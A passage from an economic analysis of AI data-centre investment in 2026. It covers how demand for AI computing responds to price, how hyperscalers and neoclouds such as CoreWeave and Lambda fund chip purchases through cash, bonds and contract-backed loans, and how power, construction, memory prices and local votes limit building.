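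The four hyperscalers then raised their spending by roughly 60% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent 84% as much as in the whole of 2024. Eighteen months after the crash, Nvidia's order book had doubled to $1 trillion, according to Wing VC, a venture capital firm.

So the prediction that efficiency would soon shrink orders was wrong. But Wing VC's description of the episode as the "cleanest natural experiment" on how demand responds seems too strong. A clean experiment would need prices to change while everything else stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues found that the posted prices of models already on sale barely moved in the eight weeks after R1's release. The same test on every other eight-week window in their data put the DeepSeek window in the middle. Labs were also releasing better reasoning models and agents, which use far more computation per request, so chip spending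 might have risen just as fast without DeepSeek.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Direct estimates for AI services lie on both sides of one, and most of them rely on OpenRouter.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities "just above one". They compared usage across hosts that sell the same open-weight model at different prices, which removes differences in model quality. But a customer who switches to a cheaper host adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for AI work as a whole must be lower. The researchers see limited scope for a Jevons effect.

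Zhang and colleagues compared models using 11,004 weekly observations of 261 model versions and found a price elasticity of about 0.7, controlling for capability and speed. This could be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make their buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity below one is also odd for a profit-seeking company, which could earn more by raising its price and selling less. When they looked only at price changes within a single version, they got 0.36, with a margin of error that includes zero.

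*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports a much lower figure. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This is a simple correlation with no adjustment for quality, so it is weak evidence of how use would change if a given model became cheaper.

*GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a temporary discount during which daily use of OpenAI's mid-range model on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and use of its cheapest model rose 13.8-fold. The two models' combined share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other companies' share fell. Use of other companies' models still rose slightly, so some of the extra use was probably new work rather than work moved from those models. It is hard to say how much, because OpenRouter was growing quickly anyway.

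All of these estimates have two problems that bias them in opposite directions. Estimates for a single model or host include customers switching between sellers, which overstates how much total demand responds to price. But they mostly capture quick reactions, which understates the long-run response, because a company may need months to build a product around cheaper AI. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes short-run from long-run elasticities in this way. Shortages may also hide some of the response. Andy Jassy said in the second quarter that Amazon would not have enough capacity for all of its 2026 demand, and customers who can't get machines can't react to a lower price. OpenRouter's data also misses large companies with negotiated contracts.

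Ordinary cloud computing has a longer record than AI but is an imperfect guide to it. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013. They also cite two more recent studies, one estimating 0.63 to 0.94 and the other about 0.5.

Total use of AI has grown quickly, but probably more because of better models, new users and agents than because of falling prices. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. But models also improved over that time, so A rose as well. On OpenRouter, weekly use grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Falling quality-adjusted prices could explain all of that growth only if the elasticity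 were about 2.9, more than twice any of the estimates from AI or cloud services above.

The evidence is therefore weak. The short-run elasticity for AI work as a whole seems most likely to be somewhat below one, and the long-run elasticity could easily be above one.

### Why the elasticity could fall

The formula assumes that customers respond as strongly to the tenth price cut as to the first. Hull and Sattath give an example where demand is a straight line, Q = 1 + 3(1 − p), with today's price and quantity both set at 1. The elasticity starts at 3, well above the level of 1 beyond which greater efficiency increases the need for computation. If work becomes 1.2 times cheaper, customers buy 1.5 times as much, and the need for computation rises by 25%. If it becomes ten times cheaper, they buy only 3.7 times as much, and the need for computation falls by 63%. Even at a price of zero, they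 would want only four times today's amount.

Some uses may already be close to that point. *State of AI* suggests that translation and trivia, which are cheap and account for little traffic, may be largely "solved". Someone who already has a good translation of a letter has little reason to request another.

As AI gets cheaper, computing also makes up a smaller share of a job's cost. Suppose computing is 40% of the cost and staff time is the rest. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing then makes the job 36% cheaper. If computing is only 4% of the cost, the same fall saves 3.6%, and few customers will order much more work because of it.

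New uses make demand for AI less likely to saturate. An agent can read and write far more text than its user would look at, and Wing VC notes that the median prompt on OpenRouter quadrupled in length between late 2023 and late 2025. Longer prompts increase the computation per request even as each token gets cheaper.

How much new demand the industry needs depends heavily on the elasticity. If the four hyperscalers held their spending flat in 2027, their stock of machines would still grow by about 38%. At an elasticity of 1.3, a 3.4-fold fall in costs would create enough demand to fill the new machines. At 0.7, the same fall would cut the need for machines by 31%, so to fill them, better models and new users would have to double the demand for AI work at any given price within the year. Demand has recently grown faster than that, since spending on language models doubled in roughly half a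 year while prices were falling.

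## How the spending is funded, and where the money could run out

Buyers pay for accelerators years before the rent from customers covers the cost. Amazon and Microsoft can cover the gap with cash from their retail and software businesses. A neocloud usually has to borrow, so cautious lenders can limit how many chips it buys even when customers want more.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

Cash from existing businesses is the strongest source of funding because it doesn't depend on lenders agreeing to renew it. In the year to September 2025, it covered all of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure and left $209 billion of free cash flow. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow in the following year was 70% lower, at $62 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft's was about $18.6 billion, down roughly 27% from a year earlier, according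 to 罗.

Most of that drop came in a single quarter. The twelve-month total was $151 billion in June, and it fell by $88 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the sum. Another drop of that size would take it to about minus $26 billion by the end of the year. Some of the decline may be temporary, since a European Commission fine and inventory purchases for TPU sales also reduced Alphabet's cash flow.

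The four companies' businesses generated very roughly $650 to $700 billion of cash over the year, judging by their free cash flow plus capital expenditure. If that grows by 20% in 2027 and spending reaches the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects, the companies will have to find another $160 to $220 billion, before paying any dividends or buying back shares.

### Bonds, leases and project companies

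The four could probably borrow that much. The rating agency Moody's estimated in July that they, Oracle and CoreWeave together had about $460 billion of direct debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. That is less than the four companies' businesses generate in a year. Moody's warned that the spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at all six companies but saw little immediate danger to the ratings of the four largest.

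Direct debt excludes leases that have not started, which come to $329 billion at Microsoft alone. It also excludes borrowing by project companies, which are separate businesses that each own one or a few data centres. Meta has agreed to invest about $8 billion, or 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas. Outside investors and lenders must supply the other $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029. If Meta no longer wanted the space, the amount it owed would depend on the terms of the leases.

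Bond investors and banks have so far lent heavily. By late August, banks and technology companies had raised more than $400 billion of debt for AI projects in 2026, according to 中财网's *Lambda获10亿债务融资购英伟达AI芯片租给微软* (2026).

### Oracle and the unsold construction loans

Developers often pay for a data centre with a bridge loan, a temporary bank loan that they expect to replace with bonds. The bank plans to hold the debt briefly and pass the risk to other investors. If those investors don't take it on, the loan uses up lending capacity that the bank had set aside for the next project.

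The Financial Times reported that banks had spent months seeking buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centres linked to Oracle, according to the Swedish business site Realtid (Colliander 2026, *Bankernas AI-larm*).

A guarantee from a hyperscaler doesn't remove all the risk from a construction loan. For a campus in Hubbard, Texas, that Anthropic will rent, banks arranged about $15 billion of debt, including a $14 billion bridge loan. Google is expected to guarantee Anthropic's rent and power payments in return for a stake of around 20%. But the guarantee takes effect only when the building is finished, so until then investors carry the risk of delays and cost overruns. Colliander reports that the bonds will probably get a junk rating, meaning rating agencies see a substantial risk of default.

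Oracle has much less room to borrow than the four larger companies. In July, Moody's rated it two notches above junk with a negative outlook, and S&P had just cut it to one notch above junk. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so a downgrade to junk could shrink the pool of lenders.

In October Oracle told investors when it expects to need less outside money. It expects capital expenditure to fall in its 2029 financial year, which begins in June 2028, and it capped additional funding before the 2030 financial year at $20 billion. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of financial 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in financial 2029. Its shares rose as much as 13% that day.

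Oracle, a large buyer, plans to cut its spending, but this is weak evidence that demand is about to fall, since Oracle expects its revenue to keep growing quickly. Pressure from investors and rating agencies seems a better explanation. If OpenAI paid late or took less capacity than Oracle expects, Oracle would have to cut spending earlier or break its promise on funding.

### How a loan secured on chips works

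A neocloud with a junk credit rating can still borrow fairly cheaply if it builds the loan around a customer with a better rating. CoreWeave does this often, and *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms of seven of its loan agreements.

The borrower is usually a new company that CoreWeave sets up for one deal. It buys the accelerators from CoreWeave and receives the income from the customer's contract. Keeping the deal separate lets its lenders collect from that income before CoreWeave's other creditors can. CoreWeave guarantees most of these loans, so it can still be liable if the new company fails to repay.

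Lenders care more about the customer contract than the chips, because the chips lose value quickly. Meta's promise to pay rent for several years can therefore support a loan that CoreWeave could not get on its own credit. Banks have long financed power plants in a similar way, relying on a utility's promise to buy the electricity. In March 2026 Moody's rated an $8.5 billion CoreWeave facility A3, well inside investment grade, the range that agencies consider relatively safe. It was the first such rating for a loan secured on computing equipment and a customer contract, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026).

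Lenders then decide how much of the equipment's cost to cover, and in CoreWeave's agreements the share ranges from 60% to 90%. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave* that one loan covers 90% of the cost for one class of customer, reportedly Microsoft, and 75% for the next, reportedly OpenAI. CoreWeave therefore has to put in 2.5 times as much of its own money per dollar of equipment for the second class as for the first.

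Borrowers usually draw the money in stages. Lenders release money from Lambda's October loan only as each cluster of servers goes into service (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*). Until then, Lambda has to pay for the chips and bear the risk of delays. In August it took out $1 billion of short-term private debt to buy chips for Microsoft's use, expecting to install them quickly enough to repay the debt on time.

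Once the machines are running, the customer's payments go into the deal's own account, and the lenders take their instalments first. Two of CoreWeave's older loans require expected contract income to be at least 1.4 times the remaining debt payments. If it falls short, CoreWeave must repay faster. The newer loans follow monthly schedules set at signing. Under one agreement, if CoreWeave lets a customer pay less or leave early, it still owes the original instalments unless the lenders agree to a change. The parent company must then cover the difference.

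If the borrower defaults, the lenders can take the machines. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) explains that lenders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can in that case take over a cluster of 200,000 accelerators near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. But about 9% of modern data-centre accelerators fail each year, and a cluster is worth much less without the engineers who know how to keep it working. Lenders might recover more by keeping the original operator in place on easier terms.

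A borrower can default even when its customer is financially strong. In the contracts that CoreWeave has filed, the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing. CoreWeave could therefore default on a loan backed by a Meta contract if it finishes the data centre late.

### How much a cautious lender can cut orders

The share of the cost that lenders advance has a large effect on how many chips a company can buy. If equipment costs C and lenders advance a share a, the buyer must supply

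E = (1 − a) × C

If lenders cut the share they advance from 80% to 50%, a buyer of $1 billion of equipment would need $500 million of its own money instead of $200 million. A buyer that still had only $200 million could buy $400 million of equipment, so its orders would fall by 60% even though its customers wanted as much computing as before.

| Share advanced by lenders | Buyer's money needed for $1 billion of equipment | Equipment that $200 million can buy |
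|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 80% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 70% | $300 million | $667 million |
| 60% | $400 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $400 million |

Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). If lenders covered 80% of that, CoreWeave would need $9.2 billion from elsewhere, and if they covered 50%, it would need $23 billion.

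Customers can supply part of the buyer's share by paying in advance. CoreWeave expects to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, nearly enough to fill the gap at 80%. But prepayments make the loan harder to repay, because customers who have already paid won't pay again when the instalments fall due.

Lenders have not cut their share of the cost for every customer. CoreWeave's August loan, which relies on a mix of customers, covers at most 70% of the cost, but the company said in November that its next investment-grade loan would cover more than 90%. On those terms, each dollar CoreWeave puts in would buy at least three times as much equipment for the customer that lenders trust most.

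### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

Two loans from 2026 show how lenders price the chance that a customer leaves.

| | CoreWeave, August | Lambda, October |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $2.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Interest rate | 5.5 points above the benchmark | 6.78%, fixed |
| Moody's rating | Ba2 (junk) | Baa1 (investment grade) |
| Other rating | BB+ from Fitch (junk) | A (low) from Morningstar DBRS (investment grade) |
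| Customers | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies | Two investment-grade companies |

The benchmark is SOFR, a market interest rate for overnight dollar loans. If it stays around 4%, CoreWeave pays about 9.5%, nearly three percentage points more than Lambda.

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign that lenders trust the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly payments at 9.5% interest, it would still owe about $1.2 billion when the average contract ended. It would then have to renew the contracts or find new customers at market rents.

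If the original contracts bring in 1.4 times the debt payments after running costs, the ratio used in the two older loans, new contracts could bring in up to 29% less and still cover the debt. That margin would have been too small in the last downturn, when an index of H100 spot rents fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025 (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). Rents have since recovered. Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). The lenders are relying on rents holding up better over the next three years than they did from 2023 to 2025.

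Lambda's loans depend more on named customers than on future rents. Contracted customer payments are due to repay its $926 million August loan in full by the time it matures at the end of 2030, according to *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*. Lambda sold the October loan to insurers and other investors who want steady, long-term payments and will accept a lower return as long as they don't have to guess what a used accelerator will earn.

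### Money from suppliers and new shareholders

Nvidia helps many of its customers pay for its chips. Dina (2026) found in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* that Nvidia is Lambda's investor, supplier and largest customer. Lambda's August loan pays for Nvidia chips that Lambda then rents back to Nvidia, whose good credit makes the loan cheaper. Such circular deals make demand for chips harder to judge, but lenders mainly care whether Nvidia will pay.

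In August Nvidia announced a plan to mobilise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. It also announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment there.

In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company's data-centre loan guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). The guarantee therefore can't rescue a project that never finds lenders, although the prospect of one may help to attract them.

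Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in the third quarter, so five months of profit at that rate would cover the guarantee. But as with other circular deals, OpenAI would be most likely to miss payments when Nvidia's own profits were falling.

Suppliers can also let a buyer pay later. CoreWeave's debt of this kind grew from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter. CoreWeave, as the parent company, is responsible for this debt, so the supplier can pursue CoreWeave itself if payments stop.

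Selling shares is the most flexible source of funding, because a company never has to repay shareholders, but it also depends most on investors' mood. CoreWeave has a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them at the early December price of $54.62 would raise about $1.9 billion, or 4% of what analysts expect the company to spend in 2027. Nvidia has put $2 billion into CoreWeave's shares this year.

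Lambda is seeking up to $4 billion from investors led by Blackstone and Coatue before a listing planned for 2027, according to 金融界's *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026). The deal would value Lambda at $14.5 billion before the new money, giving the new investors up to about 22% of the company. Lambda needs the cash because its backlog grew from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, and it must buy the machines before customers pay.

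A single contract with Anthropic accounts for $35 billion of that backlog. Anthropic has been preparing its own stock-market listing and may need the proceeds to meet its computing commitments. Weak demand for its shares would therefore worry Lambda's lenders too.

### The scare of autumn 2026

CoreWeave relied heavily on its own unsecured bonds and convertible notes in 2026. Buyers of unsecured debt have no claim on particular chips or contracts, and convertible notes can turn into shares. In June, CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of bonds at 9.625% interest and €2 billion at 8.5%, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes and $1.25 Billion Notes* (2026).

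In October the investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing that the yield on a $1.25 billion CoreWeave bond had briefly passed 15%. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price if the company paid everything it owed, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave's shares dropped more than 15% on October 14. Oracle fell 8.8%, Dell about 11% and the chip maker AMD nearly 6% (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*).

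Intrator told employees that the market was acting irrationally and that CoreWeave's backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September and the debt about $46.9 billion. But comparing the two makes CoreWeave's finances look stronger than they are, because the company must also pay for electricity, staff and many machines it hasn't yet bought before it can collect the revenue in the backlog.

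CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but its operating income of $207 million did not cover its interest cost, which rose from $310 million to $846 million over the same period. The company lost $709 million, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Operating income is calculated after deducting depreciation, which uses no cash, so CoreWeave had more cash for interest than that figure suggests. It must also repay principal, and the amount due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the quarter.

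CoreWeave responded by promising not to sell more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027 at current yields. Its debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors found that more than half of the increase, $14.5 billion, came from senior and convertible notes at the parent. CoreWeave now plans to rely on loans tied to contracts, customer prepayments, supplier credit and its own cash flow. Its finance chief still expects to raise some money at the parent, but less than $5 billion through 2027.

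Other neoclouds found it harder to borrow for long periods. In October Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while the junk-bond market waited for the US midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Nebius must replace that money within a year, even if lenders are less willing to fund AI by then.

The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates and that investors expected another rise soon. The direct effect on CoreWeave was probably small, and investors' doubts about the company mattered far more. At the end of September, CoreWeave had about $17.6 billion of loans tied to particular deals. Even if all of them had floating rates and the company had bought no protection, a quarter-point rise would cost it about $44 million a year. By comparison, issuing just $1 billion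 of new bonds at 15% instead of 9.625% would cost an extra $54 million a year.

### Who can still borrow

In late October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He contrasted them with SpaceX, which has income from rockets and satellite internet and had raised $40 billion of debt for accelerators.

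CoreWeave's next loan is a partial counterexample. In December it borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at three percentage points above the benchmark rate, secured on chips for a Meta contract. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, which let CoreWeave lower the rate by a quarter of a point from early discussions. This shows that a neocloud could still borrow. But Meta can pay the rent from its advertising income, so the loan also fits Musk's view that lenders want income from outside AI.

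CoreWeave's unsecured bonds recovered much less. 金融界 reports that the $1.25 billion issue fell to 71.75 cents on the dollar in late November, then climbed back to 79.25. The bonds pay 9.625% interest and have a little under six years to run, so those prices imply yields of about 18% and 15%. The rebound only brought the bonds back to roughly the level that had alarmed investors in October. Insurance against a CoreWeave default still cost more than twice as much as in June.

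A wider credit crisis would require losses to spread well beyond CoreWeave. Banks with unsold construction loans could lend less to other projects, and insurers now own chip-backed debt that depends on a few large customers. But borrowers repay part of the principal on most chip-backed loans every month or quarter, which gives lenders some protection as the chips age. Ordinary bonds lack this protection because the borrower repays the principal only at the end. The hyperscalers' strong balance sheets make a general collapse less likely, although their guarantees and leases would expose them to more of the losses.

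CoreWeave plans to spend $37 to $39 billion in 2026, about 5% as much as the four hyperscalers combined. A credit squeeze confined to neoclouds would therefore reduce chip orders only modestly, and hyperscalers might buy some of the chips that neoclouds couldn't afford. The squeeze could also push rents up, since fewer new machines would reach customers who still wanted them. But if investors also stopped funding AI labs, OpenAI and others that depend on new money would have to rent less just as the machines already on order arrived, leaving suppliers with more chips than customers could pay for.

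## Power, construction, memory and political limits on building

A company with plenty of cash or credit may still be unable to use more accelerators. The chips need electricity, cooling and a finished building, and a holdup in any of these delays income from the rest of the investment.

### What has to be ready before a chip can earn anything

A data centre gets electricity from the grid or from generators on site. Transformers change its voltage, and switchgear distributes it and cuts it off when something fails. The building needs powerful cooling because the chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The servers need memory to hold models and data, and fast networking so thousands of accelerators can work on one job.

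Waits for the grid, electrical equipment and construction vary widely. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) gives figures for the grid and electrical equipment. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* covers the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical construction time.

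| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in the most crowded metropolitan areas | 7–10 years |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | more than 3 years on average |
| Other critical electrical equipment | usually more than 1 year |
| Construction of the data centre | 12–18 months |
| Whole project, from buying land to delivery | can exceed 4 years |

Developers work on many of these steps at the same time, so the waits don't simply add up. The opening date is roughly

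Opening date = latest date on which any part is ready + time to install and test

If the building and the chips are ready in March but the transformer arrives in September, the site opens after September. Getting the chips in January wouldn't open it any sooner. A contractor told Construction Dive that even a site with good land and fibre connections stalls if the utility can't commit to a date for supplying power.

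In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data centre for the neocloud Nebius in four months. Late deliveries extended the schedule to six months. The outer shell went up very quickly, but satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing the cooling for the second half of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 megawatts was ready in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the start. That is fast for the industry, but at the end of 2025 Nebius had about 25 megawatts running instead of the 100 it had expected.

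Many developers avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power, usually from gas. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that sites relying wholly or partly on their own generation make up fewer than 10% of announced large projects but nearly half of their total capacity. These developers then need turbines, a gas supply and air-pollution permits.

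Oracle has had trouble with emissions limits and gas supply at a campus in New Mexico. The original plan was for two gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but those also need gas, and the state had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the pipeline's route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

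### How many sites are late

Claims that half of the data centres due in 2026 would be late spread widely this year, but most rest on very similar numbers. In February Sightline Climate, a research firm, found that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, while about 5 gigawatts was being built. In July another firm, Currence, published the same two figures and concluded that 30% to 50% would probably be late. The figures were unlikely to stay the same for five months, so Currence's report is probably not independent evidence.

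Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that most of the missing capacity was never likely to open in 2026, because it was announced by developers who often had no permits, financing or equipment on order. They also say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of the hyperscalers' own building in North America by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centres by less than 5%. Its criticism of the 50% figure seems right, although the firm sells a competing database and a stable forecast doesn't prove that buildings opened on time.

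Past records suggest that slightly more than a quarter of projects run late. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centres scheduled to open within the next four quarters did so on time. Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects that Sightline expected in 2025 were late. Delays may be more common this year. Tom's Hardware reports in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* that SynMax, which analyses satellite images, found about 40% of sites at risk of missing their dates by more than three months, though the companies involved deny it. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled workers threaten even projects backed by large technology companies.

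A cancelled proposal is usually weak evidence about demand for chips, because developers often apply in several places for one project. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that Ohio Power's queue shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 when the utility began asking applicants to commit money. Space in finished buildings is still scarce. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, despite record construction.

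### Microsoft's missing $5 billion

In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending estimate by $5 billion because outside capacity was late. The cut is about 3% of Microsoft's plan and less than 1% of what the four hyperscalers together expect to spend.

According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some of the delayed contracts have moved into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster. So Microsoft has mostly postponed this spending rather than cancelled it.

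Microsoft didn't name the late suppliers. The research firm Aterio looked for them in satellite images for Business Insider, and the Russian technology site ServerNews summarises the results. One is probably IREN, a neocloud that is building four data centres for Microsoft in Texas under a $9.7 billion contract. The fourth building had no backup generators or cooling equipment on October 21. Another is probably Nebius, whose New Jersey project may have about 140 megawatts of its second phase slip into 2027. DataOne had trouble getting permits for its generators and then for the fuel cells it chose instead. In September regulators fined it $1 million for running generators without permission.

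A developer can still lose its customer if a project is delayed long enough. Microsoft has withdrawn from a late project in Essex, England, where it would have been the main tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. It is also dropping other projects it considers risky and debating whether to sign new contracts with neoclouds (EconoTimes, *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible*, 2026). While computing is scarce, a neocloud that loses Microsoft can probably find another tenant. In a downturn it might not, and its lenders would be left with an unfinished building.

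### Memory, and how much of the spending is inflation

Modern accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The servers around them also need large amounts of ordinary memory. A memory shortage limits how many complete systems suppliers can ship and raises the price of each one. In the spring of 2026, Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. SK Hynix, another large memory maker, had just reported that its revenue had roughly tripled.

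Dearer memory explains a good deal of the growth in capital expenditure. When Microsoft's estimate for 2026 was still $190 billion, Amy Hood said that it included $25 billion for higher component prices and was 61% more than the company had spent in 2025 (Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming*). Spending is price times quantity, so

1 + growth in spending = (1 + growth in prices) × (1 + growth in quantity)

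The estimate implies spending of about $118 billion in 2025. At the old component prices, the 2026 purchases would have cost $165 billion, 40% more than in 2025. Higher prices added another 15%, bringing the total increase to the reported 61% (1.40 × 1.15 = 1.61). About a third of the planned increase therefore came from higher prices, assuming that Hood was comparing with 2025 prices. If she was comparing with what Microsoft had expected to pay in 2026, the share due to inflation since 2025 could be larger or smaller.

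Prices probably rose more steeply for the machines themselves. If the whole $25 billion fell on the two-thirds of Microsoft's spending that goes on processors, accelerators and other short-lived assets, those assets cost around 25% more than before. Meta also cited higher component prices as one reason it raised its 2026 spending plan by $10 billion in the spring.

If the four companies spend 37% more in 2027, in line with Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars, and prices rise by another 15%, they will get only 19% more equipment. If prices instead return to their level before the earlier 15% rise, the companies could get 15% more equipment for the same spending, or the same amount of equipment for 13% less. The press would call a 13% cut in spending a slowdown, and memory makers would certainly earn less, but the supply of computing would not fall.

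Hyperscalers can pass some of the cost increase on to customers. Hood said in July that Microsoft sells much of its new capacity under newer contracts, whose prices can reflect the higher costs.

### Why delays keep rents up, and how they can store up a surplus

When a site opens late, customers compete for the machines already running, which keeps rents high. Hood cited short-term rental prices as a sign of the shortage. Since customers still want computing, the owner usually finishes the site and buys the chips later.

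Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry plans to open 10 gigawatts of data centres a year, but 3 gigawatts planned for the first year open a year late. The industry then opens 7 gigawatts in the first year and, if the second year's sites are on time, 13 in the second. Total capacity is back on plan, so there is no surplus if demand has grown as expected. But if demand has weakened, the late sites open when customers need them least. If instead 3 gigawatts slip every year, the industry opens 10 a year from the second year on but stays 3 gigawatts behind its plan, which keeps rents higher than they would be without the delays.

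Late buildings can also leave chips in storage. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft's problem was power rather than a glut of computing, and that it could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. The company lacked finished buildings with electricity. Hood had just told analysts, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

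In the financial year to June 2026, Microsoft opened 88 data centres, 31 of them in the last quarter, and nearly halved the time it takes to get newly delivered accelerators running in its largest regions. Hood still describes a severe shortage, but she now blames late capacity from outside suppliers and has not repeated Nadella's earlier complaint about idle chips. Microsoft doesn't publish a count of uninstalled accelerators, so some may still be waiting.

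A buyer can avoid most of the problem by ordering chips last, as Hood says Microsoft can. But a neocloud that expects power in June and gets it in December may already have the chips. Every three months in storage costs the owner about 6% of a server's price, based on the annual charge formula used earlier.

Lost sales can be much larger. SynMax uses a benchmark of $5 million in revenue per megawatt per quarter for companies such as IREN. At that rate, a three-month delay to the 140 megawatts in New Jersey would mean $700 million in lost revenue. The benchmark assumes rents of $3 to $6 an hour for H100-class chips, so the loss is probably smaller under a contract signed when rents were lower.

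Stored chips make a surplus harder to detect. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers an accelerator, so its revenue can stay high for months while chips pile up in its customers' warehouses. BloombergNEF found that more than enough chip manufacturing is under way to meet demand, according to Latitude Media. If that holds, power and buildings will probably limit how many chips customers can use. A memory shortage could still reduce the number of accelerators made, and so the number waiting for electricity. Scarce power also gives owners a reason to retire old chips early and use the electricity for better ones.

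### Votes and moratoriums

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. In November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They rejected projects or approved restrictions, such as bans and temporary freezes, in 40 of the 41 (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). Voters were worried about electricity bills and local control, according to Betz (*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). Mahoney also cites pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

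The votes are consistent with national polls. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from March in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey from the summer, 54% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

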